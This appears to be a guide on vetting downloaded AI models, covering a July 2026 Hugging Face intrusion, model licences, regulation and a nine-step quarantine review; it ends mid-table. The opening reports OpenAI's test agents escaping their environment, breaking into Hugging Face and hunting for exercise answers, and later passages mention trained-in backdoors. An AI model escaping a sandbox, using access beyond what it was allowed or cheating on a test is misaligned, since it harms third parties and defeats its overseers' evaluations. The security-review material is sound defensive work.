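In July 2026, Hugging Face had to respond to an attack on its own systems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their test environment and looked for the exercise answers on Hugging Face. They broke in by uploading datasets that made the company's processing servers disclose secrets and run code.

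| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access, and the attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
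| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using an AI system that sorts and combines security alerts, but it could have done so sooner. Several of its security tools raised alerts during the attack, but these didn't get a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 44% of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

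OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help revoke credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Hugging Face first disclosed the attack three days after it ended. The disclosure gave few details, and the company acknowledged that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. But it told users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which was more useful at that stage than a complete history. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists.

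Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed 11 days later with a much fuller account. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company soon had to correct its text to make clear that the cloud platform Modal had not itself been hacked. The agents had used an unprotected service that a customer ran on Modal.

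### What the agents reached

According to Hugging Face's incident summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking exercises. They also read records of search queries on the dataset server. Hugging Face found that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

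That summary covers customers' content. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers. The two accounts don't conflict, but an assessor who read only the first could easily underestimate how much control the agents had.

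The main worry for organisations that use the hub is whether the agents changed any public models. The evidence against tampering is stronger for Hugging Face's software than for the models. The agents had gained write access to the company's source code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes. The published container images and software packages also matched their expected digests.

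The first disclosure reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, but didn't explain how the company had checked them. Checking millions of models would be a large job, and searching access logs would provide weaker evidence than comparing every file with a trusted record. Tampering still seems unlikely, because the agents wanted the answers to their exercises and had no obvious reason to alter other people's models.

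An organisation that recorded its models' digests before 9 July can settle the question for those models by comparing the digests with the hub's current files for the same revisions. This takes little time for a few dozen models, and the same check works after any future break-in.

An outside audit would give other users more confidence. At the end of July, noze noted that no independent party had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's later report supports much of it, and OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the advisers' work concerned what OpenAI's agents did and wasn't an audit of the models on the hub.

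### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left code from their hacking exercises across its servers, and some of it looked like a rootkit, malware that hides deep inside a computer. Staff struggled to tell this code from a real rootkit, so they rebuilt any system they weren't sure about, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

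This seems sensible, even though it probably meant replacing some harmless systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that worked from a first-hand account by Hugging Face's response team, also recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than trying to reconstruct every step an AI attacker took. Replacing credentials in bulk also worked, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

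Leaked passwords and tokens also contributed to the attack. On 10 July an agent found credentials belonging to 14 users in a public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that they gave write access to the site. The hub scans uploads for leaked secrets, but these credentials still worked. An assessor should therefore ask whether the operator automatically revokes the leaked tokens it finds or only warns their owners.

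### What EU law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The requirement applies to products on the EU market, wherever the manufacturer is based.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
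|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning about it | Within 24 hours of learning about it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers send these reports through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use without selling it have narrower duties.

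The Act probably doesn't require a hub to report every malicious upload. Hosting somebody else's software on an open repository doesn't by itself make the operator responsible for it as a manufacturer, and an online service that isn't part of a product is generally outside the Act. The operator could still have duties for software it supplies itself. If a break-in exposes personal data, EU data protection law normally gives the operator 72 hours to notify the regulator.

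A company that builds a downloaded model into a product it sells, however, could face the 24-hour deadline if the released product contains a reverse-shell model. Severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a customer's systems. The company would have to find out very quickly which products and versions contain the model, which would be difficult without a bill of materials that lists file digests.

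### What to ask an operator

An assessor can now fill in most of the vulnerability-response item for Hugging Face, although several answers still have to come from the company.

| Ask for | A useful answer | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| A security contact | A private address that staff also monitor at weekends | `security@huggingface.co`; ask about weekends |
| Response targets | Separate deadlines for replying to a report, blocking a model and fixing a flaw | Removed one malicious model within two days; ask for a commitment |
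| Advisories | A feed with the names, revisions and digests of removed models | Blog posts about the July intrusion; ask about individual models |
| A bounty | Written rules on which flaws earn a reward and where researchers may put test files | Ask |
| Past incident reports | Dates, what the attacker reached and how the operator checked its models | Detailed posts on July; ask how it checked public models |

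Hub operators should have much less time to block a model than to fix a software flaw. They can disable downloads while they investigate and restore them if the report was wrong, whereas a rushed fix may cause new problems. One day would be a reasonable target for blocking a model that runs malicious code.

A hub's bounty should pay researchers for reporting ways around its scanners as well as flaws in its website. Its rules should also require researchers to store working demonstrations in private repositories. Otherwise the bounty could add to the number of public models that run unwanted code, like many of the 29 still online in September.

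An organisation with a paid contract can ask the hub to specify in writing a contact and deadlines for handling reports. One that uses the hub for free probably won't get that commitment, so it should plan as if a dangerous model could remain available indefinitely.

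## Licences and other legal limits on use

An organisation may have no legal right to use a model as it plans, even if the model passes every security check. The main limits come from the licence, which sets the conditions on which the publisher lets others use the model. Legislation can add duties regardless of what the licence allows.

### Five kinds of licence

| Kind | Examples | What it usually allows | Main condition |
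|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Almost any use, including in products for sale | Keep the licence text and copyright notices in any copies |
| Copyleft or share-alike | GPL, CC BY-SA | Any use, including commercial use | Release modified versions under the same licence if you distribute them |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Research and private use | No commercial use |
| Responsible-use | The OpenRAIL family | Commercial use | No use for listed purposes, such as surveillance; pass the same bans on to others |
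| Company | Llama 4, Kimi K3 | Commercial use by most companies | Varies: user or revenue thresholds, naming rules, excluded regions |

Apache 2.0 and MIT make up more than 60% of the licences that publishers declare on Hugging Face (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). An organisation that only runs a model internally can easily comply with both, because their conditions mostly concern copies passed on to others.

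Non-commercial licences are harder to apply. An insurer that uses a model to sort its own post earns nothing directly from the model, but it is still running a business. A reviewer should treat that as commercial use unless a lawyer disagrees.

### Terms in company licences

Licences written by companies need the closest reading. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires any company whose products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month" to get a separate licence from Meta. The count applies on the model's release date, 5 April 2025, so a company that passed the threshold later doesn't seem to need the separate licence.

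Llama 4's use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, also withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies with a "principal place of business" in the European Union. People who use a finished product containing the model are exempt. Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* repeats the exclusion, so a European customer can't assume that a listing in a cloud catalogue includes permission. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

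Chinese companies have used regional limits too. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 licence, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as *tencent hunyuan image 3.0 cla*, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. But Tencent released its Hy3 language model under Apache 2.0, so knowing who made a model isn't enough to know its terms.

Licence terms can also change between versions of a model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, had an MIT licence with one added paragraph. It required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot AI kept a similar rule for Kimi K3 in 2026 and added a stricter one. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates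 earn more than $20 million in any 12 months.

The second threshold counts all of a company's revenue. A firm with $500 million in sales and a tiny model-hosting service would need an agreement even to build K3 into an unrelated product, while a retailer of the same size that doesn't host models for others would not. Internal use is exempt from both rules, but only if third parties get no access to the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities", so using K3 to draft letters to customers may not be exempt.

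Some of the licence wording is unclear. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether K2's display rule would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean data for training another model, and how to count monthly users. K3's licence still has the phrase "is used for" and doesn't define monthly users either.

### Weights, code and training data

One repository can contain material under several licences. Moonshot's licence for K3 lists the weights, configuration files, code and documentation as covered, but not training data. Other publishers put their code under MIT on GitHub and their weights under a stricter licence on Hugging Face, so a reviewer who looks only at GitHub could record the wrong terms. The review record should have separate entries for weights, code and data.

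The licensing of training data is usually the least certain of the three. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, a text-search model used by 1,656 applications on GitHub. The model is labelled Apache 2.0, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT licence label although the rights holders had given no permission. In a lawsuit against Anthropic that involved the books, a US court held that training on them was fair use but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Jewitt and colleagues argue that applications built on models trained on such data inherit a risk of takedown demands. For an organisation that only downloads a model, the more likely problem is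 probably that the publisher has to withdraw it, since the settlement concerned Anthropic's own copying.

### Why the licence field is weak evidence

Uploaders fill in the licence field themselves, and many leave it blank. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 188,976 of about 317,000 language models, or 60%, had no licence information. Missing licence information seems to be less common among popular models, such as those in Erfan and colleagues' sample. Under ordinary copyright rules, a blank field means that nobody has given permission to use the model.

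A label without the licence text is a milder problem. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found the full licence text in only 4.2% of 4,077 models with a permissive label. Just 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent verified organisations, seven (1.5%) had both.

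Permissive licences require anyone who redistributes a model to include these texts, which is difficult if the publisher never supplied them. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse could then fall outside the licence. A lawsuit seems unlikely when the publisher clearly meant to share the model. An organisation can ask the publisher to add the file, and keep a dated copy of the page in the meantime.

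A wrong label is more serious, because the person who chose it may have had no right to offer those terms.

### How restrictions disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from training data to finished software. They collected records for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 2025. For the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, they searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded the model instead of just mentioning it, and found about 136,000 projects. A rule-based tool compared the licences at both ends of each link and counted a conflict when one licence required something that the other prohibited.

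| Link | Links compared | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% |
| Model to software project | 362,424 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to software project | 204,307 | 25.0% |

Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, also had an AI-specific licence. In 85% of the licence conflicts between models and projects, the project had replaced such a licence with a permissive one.

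The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the tool's assumption that a project must pass on the model's terms. Only 3.2% of the same links conflict under a European Union compatibility table that lacks AI-specific rules. Many of the projects probably contain no weights and download the model when someone runs them. A lawyer might see nothing wrong with putting that code under MIT, but the person running it still has to follow the model's licence and may never learn that it exists.

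This objection is weaker for the link between a model and its fine-tuned derivatives, which Laufer and colleagues studied. They analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 parent–child pairs. The licence changed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000, mostly from company and responsible-use licences to permissive and copyleft ones. Some licences allow derivatives under different terms, so not every change is a breach. But Gemma's licence, for example, required anyone sharing a derivative to provide a copy of its terms, and Gemma derivatives most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

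Newer audits found much the same. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied automatic rules to 908,449 related models and flagged 55.46% of them. Most of these had missing or inconsistent licence information, which is not necessarily a breach. A more worrying 13.2% had lost restrictive licence terms from an ancestor model.

Licence problems vary with how a derivative model is made. In 8.05% of fine-tuning links, developers replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, perhaps because they believed that extra training had created an independent model. They did this in only 1.59% of adapter links, but 56.67% of the adapters had no licence, compared with 4.49% of their parent models.

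In their July 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. In chains where every item declared a licence, permissive terms lasted to the end 95.1% of the time, while no category of restrictive terms did so in more than 7% of cases. A few popular datasets appear in thousands of chains, so the share of all models with a missing licence in their chain could differ from 62.3%. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the study could not include the others.

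Automatic tools also report more conflicts than developers confirm. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains they examined, but they counted MIT-licensed software that uses an Apache 2.0 model, a combination most developers would consider routine. They reported 60 conflicts to the projects' developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight of those. The other 49 may be false alarms, or the developers may not have replied yet.

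### A procedure for deciding

A reviewer can get from a label to a decision in five steps.

1. Trace the model through every declared parent until no parent remains. If the publisher names none, look at the architecture in the configuration file and, if necessary, test the model's lineage.
2. Save a dated copy of each ancestor's licence and use policy, and of the terms for any custom code and declared datasets.
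3. Compare the terms with each other. A publisher can't give away rights that an earlier owner kept, so the stricter terms still matter.
4. Compare them with the planned use: the organisation's location, its users and revenue, the purpose, and whether anyone outside will get a copy.
5. Allow the model, allow it with duties, refer it to a lawyer or refuse it.

Tracing a model's ancestors can take a while. One merged model that Han and colleagues examined, `NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1`, lists three parents but has 19 ancestors. One of those ancestors has a non-commercial licence, which a reviewer who checked only the parents could have missed.

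Suppose a Canadian retailer wants a customer-service chatbot and finds `example-org/support-assistant`, which is labelled Apache 2.0 but lists Llama 4 Scout as its base model. Meta's terms include rules that Apache 2.0 does not. Users must comply with Meta's use policy, and any copies they pass on must include a notice that Meta owns the copyright. According to The Decoder, developers must also display "Built with Llama" and start the names of their own models with "Llama".

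The label can therefore apply, at most, to what the fine-tuner added. The retailer should record the model under Meta's licence and base its decision on those terms. The table shows how the answer changes with the plan.

| Planned use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadian retailer runs the chatbot on its website | Allow with duties | Follow the use policy and display "Built with Llama" |
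| It also sells software that contains the weights | Allow with duties | Include Meta's licence and notice, and correct the Apache label |
| A German retailer runs the weights itself | Refuse unless Meta gives permission | Scout is multimodal, so the EU exclusion applies |
| The German retailer buys the finished chatbot from the Canadian one | Allow, or refer if it will receive the weights | End users of a product are exempt |
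| The fine-tuner has removed Scout's image features, and a German company wants the text-only result | Refer | It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies |
| Any of these companies chooses a Hy3 derivative with Apache 2.0 at every step, for internal use | Allow | No restriction to inherit |

According to Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, the 700-million-user rule also doesn't apply to someone who receives the model as part of an integrated product.

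Correcting a licence label solves many conflicts. The rule-based tool in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. But relabelling does not make a non-commercial base model suitable for a paid product, so the organisation has to choose another base model or buy a commercial licence.

Asking the publisher to clarify a licence may not help. Wang and colleagues found that half of the licence discussions on Hugging Face's model pages were still unresolved after two years. A reviewer could give the publisher a week or two to answer before looking for a different model.

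### What gating records

Gating a model shows users its licence before they download the model. The gate records which account was used to request access, when, and whether the terms were accepted. A publisher can also ask for a name, an employer and a purpose, and approve each request by hand. In a dispute, these records are useful evidence that someone agreed to the licence.

But a gate only controls the first download. It can't verify the user's answers or monitor what they do with the files afterwards. A colleague can bypass it by copying the weights from a shared drive, as can anyone who downloads a derivative from an ungated page. In the retailer's case, staff could download `support-assistant` without seeing Meta's terms.

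A model without an access gate can still have licence conditions. Under Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, people accept the terms "by clicking to agree or by using" the model. An organisation should decide who may accept terms on its behalf and keep a copy of what that person accepted. Otherwise, a researcher with a personal account could commit the organisation to conditions that nobody else there has read.

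### Whether copyright and use limits bind

Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. Copyright normally covers human creative work, but an automatic process calculates the weights. Developers can argue that their choices about data and training were creative. If copyright doesn't apply, a licence may work only as a contract with people who accepted it, so it might not bind someone who got the file elsewhere.

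It is especially uncertain whether courts would enforce limits on use. In their audit of permissive labels, Jewitt and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile. But courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences, including a US court in Jacobsen v. Katzer and a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages in a 2024 case about the GPL. Both cases concerned software code, which copyright clearly protects, so they are only a partial guide to how a court would treat model weights.

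A related dispute is whether weights count as a copy or derivative of their training data. If courts decide they do, a dataset's share-alike terms could apply to every model trained on it. US courts have ruled both ways on whether training is fair use. One rejected the defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, while another largely accepted it in Kadrey v. Meta.

An organisation gains little by betting on how a court would rule. Ross Intelligence shut down because of the cost of its case, long before any final judgment. It is sensible to treat a licence's limits as binding, especially when a similar model with clearer terms is available. An organisation that publishes its own model should assume that its licence's limits are not binding and should not rely on them to prevent misuse.

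### Limits outside the licence

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which give its non-binding interpretation of the Act, suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

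Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's own documents uses far less than the Commission's threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original model. Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, seems to be well above it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor launched the model without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, and confirmed this after users noticed. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind the model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as went into the original, or nine times the threshold.

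Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership, so the case isn't evidence of a licence breach. But it shows how a customer could unknowingly use a derivative of a Chinese model, which matters to organisations whose contracts or policies restrict models by origin.

Such restrictions may increase in the United States. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, as examples. They warned that removing these models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

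The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is plausible for a model from any country, because backdoors can be trained into it. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence. An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't send its prompts to the developer, which avoids one common worry about Chinese AI services.

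The report has no legal force. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but the bill has no legal force either. A company with federal customers should still check its contracts and record the country of origin of every ancestor model, so that it can respond quickly if the rules change.

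On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Models already on hubs therefore seem exempt, but new releases could arrive later or not at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

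| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | What a reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Estimate the computing used for any modification, and check the rules for the planned use |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | Guidance, not binding | Use the one-third threshold as a first test |
| US House report on Chinese models | Recommendations, not law | Record the origin of each model and its ancestors |
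| US bill on open models | Bill, not law | Watch for changes |
| China's export controls | Draft, with advance registration for exporters in the meantime | Keep internal copies of Chinese models in use |

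## Reviewing a model before it enters the internal registry

An organisation needs to combine these checks into one review and finish it before anyone relies on the model. Many organisations may have no such process. In its *SAFE-AI* security framework, MITRE, a US non-profit that does government research, expects most organisations to run other people's models with "little or no method of determining the risks". This is MITRE's judgement, not a survey result.

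### The review in nine steps

The review takes place in quarantine, an isolated store that holds a downloaded model until somebody approves or rejects it. Production systems cannot access this store.

| Step | Input | Action | Output | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A team's need | State the purpose, the data the model will see and what it may do | A request with an owner and a risk tier | The purpose is unclear, or an approved model already does the job |
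| 2. Fetch | Repository name and commit identifier | Download that revision into quarantine and compute digests | Files and a list of digests | The revision is missing, or the hub redirects to another account |
| 3. Identity and signature | The files and the publisher's own website | Confirm the account and verify any signature | Evidence of who published the model | The account looks false, or the signature fails |
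| 4. Scans | All files in quarantine | Scan them, read any custom code and compare the chat template with the original | A result for every file, with scanner versions | An alarm has no explanation, or a scanner gives no result |
| 5. Conversion | Pickle weights | Convert them to safetensors | A new weights file and its digest | Conversion needs unrestricted pickle loading, or the numbers change |
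| 6. Isolated load | The files production would use | Load the model and run sample inputs without network access or credentials | A log of files opened, programs started and connections tried | The model tries to do something its task doesn't need |
| 7. Licence | Terms of the model and its ancestors | Compare them with the planned use | Allow, allow with duties, refer or refuse | The answer is "refuse", or a lawyer hasn't replied |
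| 8. Tests | The model and examples of the real work | Measure quality and look for strange behaviour | Scores beside those of the base model | The model misses a pass mark set in advance, or behaves oddly |
| 9. Record | All earlier results | Decide, then sign the record and the digests | An entry in the internal registry | Any result is missing |

After stopping a review, the reviewer can ask the publisher about an alarm or try another scanner instead of rejecting the model immediately. The model stays in quarantine in the meantime.

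The order mostly puts quick, safe checks before those that run the model. The licence decision is an exception, since a licence can be read safely at any time. A reviewer who starts with it may avoid the rest of the work if the licence rules out the model.

Conversion opens the pickle file, so the reviewer should do it on an isolated machine with PyTorch's weights-only setting on. The new file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature does not cover it. The reviewer should record both digests and confirmation that every tensor has kept its values. The reviewer should also leave the pickle file out of the approved copy, because somebody may load it by mistake.

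Conversion copies the weights exactly, so it preserves any backdoor or data hidden in them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, Australian-led guidance that agencies from seven other countries endorsed, suggests that compressing or further training a model can disrupt hidden malware but often reduces the model's performance somewhat. Neither compression nor further training reliably removes a trained-in backdoor.

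A quarantined model is stored in a local folder, so the isolated load needs a version of Transformers with the June 2026 fix for local folders. The reviewer should discard the machine afterwards, in case the model changed something on it.

### Setting the depth of the review

A full review of every model would waste effort on harmless ones. One workable scheme rates five factors.

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
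|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Verified organisation whose website links to the repository | Identifiable, but with weaker evidence | Unknown or new account |
| File format | Safetensors | GGUF, or pickle that loads with weights-only protection | Anything that needs unrestricted loading |
| Custom code | None | Present, but the organisation can use a library's code instead | Has to run |
| Data exposure | Public data | Internal documents | Personal data or secrets |
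| Powers | A person reads the output | Output goes straight into another system | The model can run commands, spend money or block a customer |

A model's highest rating sets its tier, because adding up points would hide serious risks. If low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, an agent with command-line access that is low on everything else scores seven. A pickle model from a lesser-known publisher, used to summarise public reports, also scores seven, although it could do much less damage.

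At the low tier, software can run most of the steps and one person can check the results. The medium tier adds tests on real work and a comparison with the base model. At the high tier, somebody also reads all custom code, tries to make the model fail and plans a gradual release.

### A news sorter and a fraud detector

Suppose a media company wants to sort public news articles by topic and chooses a small safetensors classifier with no custom code from a verified company. A mistake would put an article in the wrong folder. Every risk factor is therefore low.

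The high-risk case comes from Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned. A software company searching a public hub finds a fraud-detection model that raises fewer false alarms than any alternative. The model has no model card or other documentation, and its developer can't provide more details. The table adds some suggestions to the guide's measures.

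| Part of the review | News sorter | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A short statement of purpose | A written comparison with other models, and the reason for accepting poor documentation |
| Identity | Follow the link from the publisher's website | Look for independent evidence of who made the model |
| Scans and loading | Automatic scans and a short isolated load | Scans for malicious serialised files, a manual check of the results and a longer isolated load |
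| Licence | Confirm the declared terms | Full legal and regulatory check; refuse if nobody has granted permission |
| Tests | A few hundred labelled articles | Known fraud cases, plus transactions altered to evade detection |
| Release | Normal | Low-risk cases first, with extra monitoring and a notice to users |

The guide also suggests contracting former members of the model's development team to help with testing. That would be useful, but a company that can't get basic documentation may struggle to find these people.

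The fraud detector's main attraction is that it raises fewer false alarms, but this is also a reason for caution, because a model that flags fewer transactions will tend to do the same. A backdoor could also make it ignore one criminal's payments while it scores well on everything else. If the company adopts the model, keeping the old detector running beside it would limit the damage. Rejecting the model would also be reasonable.

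### A completed review record

The record below is for a model that summarises a factory's repair reports. Every name, date, digest and result is illustrative. The last column separates what the reviewer checked from what the publisher claims.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No. 2026-114, from a maintenance engineer, 2 November 2026 | Checked |
| Purpose | Summarise internal repair reports for engineers, who can open the originals | Checked |
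| Reason for choice | More accurate than two other models on the same reports | Checked |
| Powers | Text output only; no tools or internet access | Checked |
| Risk tier | Medium, because of the publisher, pickle weights and internal data | Checked |
| Repository | `example-org/repair-summary-3b` | Checked |
| Revision | `89abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef` | Checked |
| Publisher | Small software firm; its website links to the repository; no verified badge | Checked |
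| Signature | None available | Checked |
| Base model | `example-base/chat-3b` | Claimed |
| Training data | "Repair manuals"; no dataset named | Claimed; contents unknown |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 text in both repositories; dated copies saved | Checked |
| Original weights | `pytorch_model.bin`; digest starts `4e1c90ab` | Checked |
| Scans | PickleScan and ModelScan finished without alarms; versions and output attached | Checked |
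| Custom code | None | Checked |
| Conversion | Safetensors; digest starts `b07d52f3`; all tensors match the original | Checked |
| Chat template | Identical to the base model's; digest starts `71fa3c06` | Checked |
| Other files | Configuration and tokenizer; full digests attached | Checked |
| Isolated load | 20 sample reports; no unexpected files, programs or connections | Checked |
| Task test | Engineers accepted 188 of 200 summaries; pass mark 180; base model 171 | Checked |
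| Behaviour test | 500 prompts, no unexplained difference from the base model; a rare trigger remains possible | Checked |
| Known limits | English only; sometimes omits part numbers | Checked |
| Decision | Approved for this purpose only, 16 November 2026 | Checked |
| Approvers | A security reviewer and the manager responsible for repair data | Checked |
| Expiry | 16 May 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs | Checked |
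| Record signature | Registry key; covers this record and all full digests | Checked |

The attached scanner output lets a later reviewer reinterpret a result instead of trusting the word "passed". *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) argues that model cards and similar documents seldom provide machine-readable evidence tied to specific threats. An organisation can keep some of this evidence in its own records.

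Anyone who can change the model files should not also be able to change the signed record. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends archiving an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof location and storing the digests or encryption keys in a separate secure vault.

### Who approves, and for how long

The person who requests a model shouldn't also approve it. They have already chosen the model and may have a deadline, which makes it tempting to dismiss a warning as a false alarm. Requesters should still help with the task tests, because they know what a good answer looks like.

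A trained member of the security or platform team can approve low-risk models alone. Medium-risk models also need approval from whoever is responsible for the data. For high-risk models, a senior manager who would answer for any harm should accept the remaining risk in writing. In a small firm, two qualified people can review each other's requests.

Official guidance supports this separation only indirectly. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US standards institute, recommends that a qualified person outside the design team review a software design. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends using independent security testers. Neither document specifies who may approve a downloaded model.

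Approvals should expire because scanners improve and researchers find new flaws. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" according to risk, with continuous, daily or weekly action for high risks and quarterly or annual action for lower ones. An organisation could reasonably renew approvals every three months at the high tier, every six at the medium tier and every year at the low tier, with automatic scans in between. When an approval expires, blocking new deployments and giving the owner a short deadline is usually better than shutting down a working service.

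Some changes need a new review before the expiry date.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New revision | Compare all digests, then review every changed file and repeat the tests if the model could behave differently |
| Changed chat template | Template comparison, isolated load and behaviour tests |
| New security advisory | Check whether it applies; suspend the model first if it may be running malicious code |
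| New use | Risk tier, licence decision and tests |

Digests keep this manageable because the reviewer can use them to see which files have changed. If only the README has changed, the reviewer can read the new text, confirm that all other digests match and update the record. A new use can require much more work even when no file has changed. For example, if the factory wanted its summariser to order spare parts, the model would move to the high tier.

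### What official guidance says about each step

Official guidance covers most of the nine steps, usually in a sentence or two. The clearest instruction comes from the NSA document, which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to quarantine new models in what they call a "secure development zone" and inspect them there before running them in the normal business environment.

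The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* dates from 31 January 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The code became the basis for ETSI's standard, and the two have almost identical provisions on outside models. Under both, organisations that deploy a poorly documented model have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards.

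| Step | What the guidance recommends | What an organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
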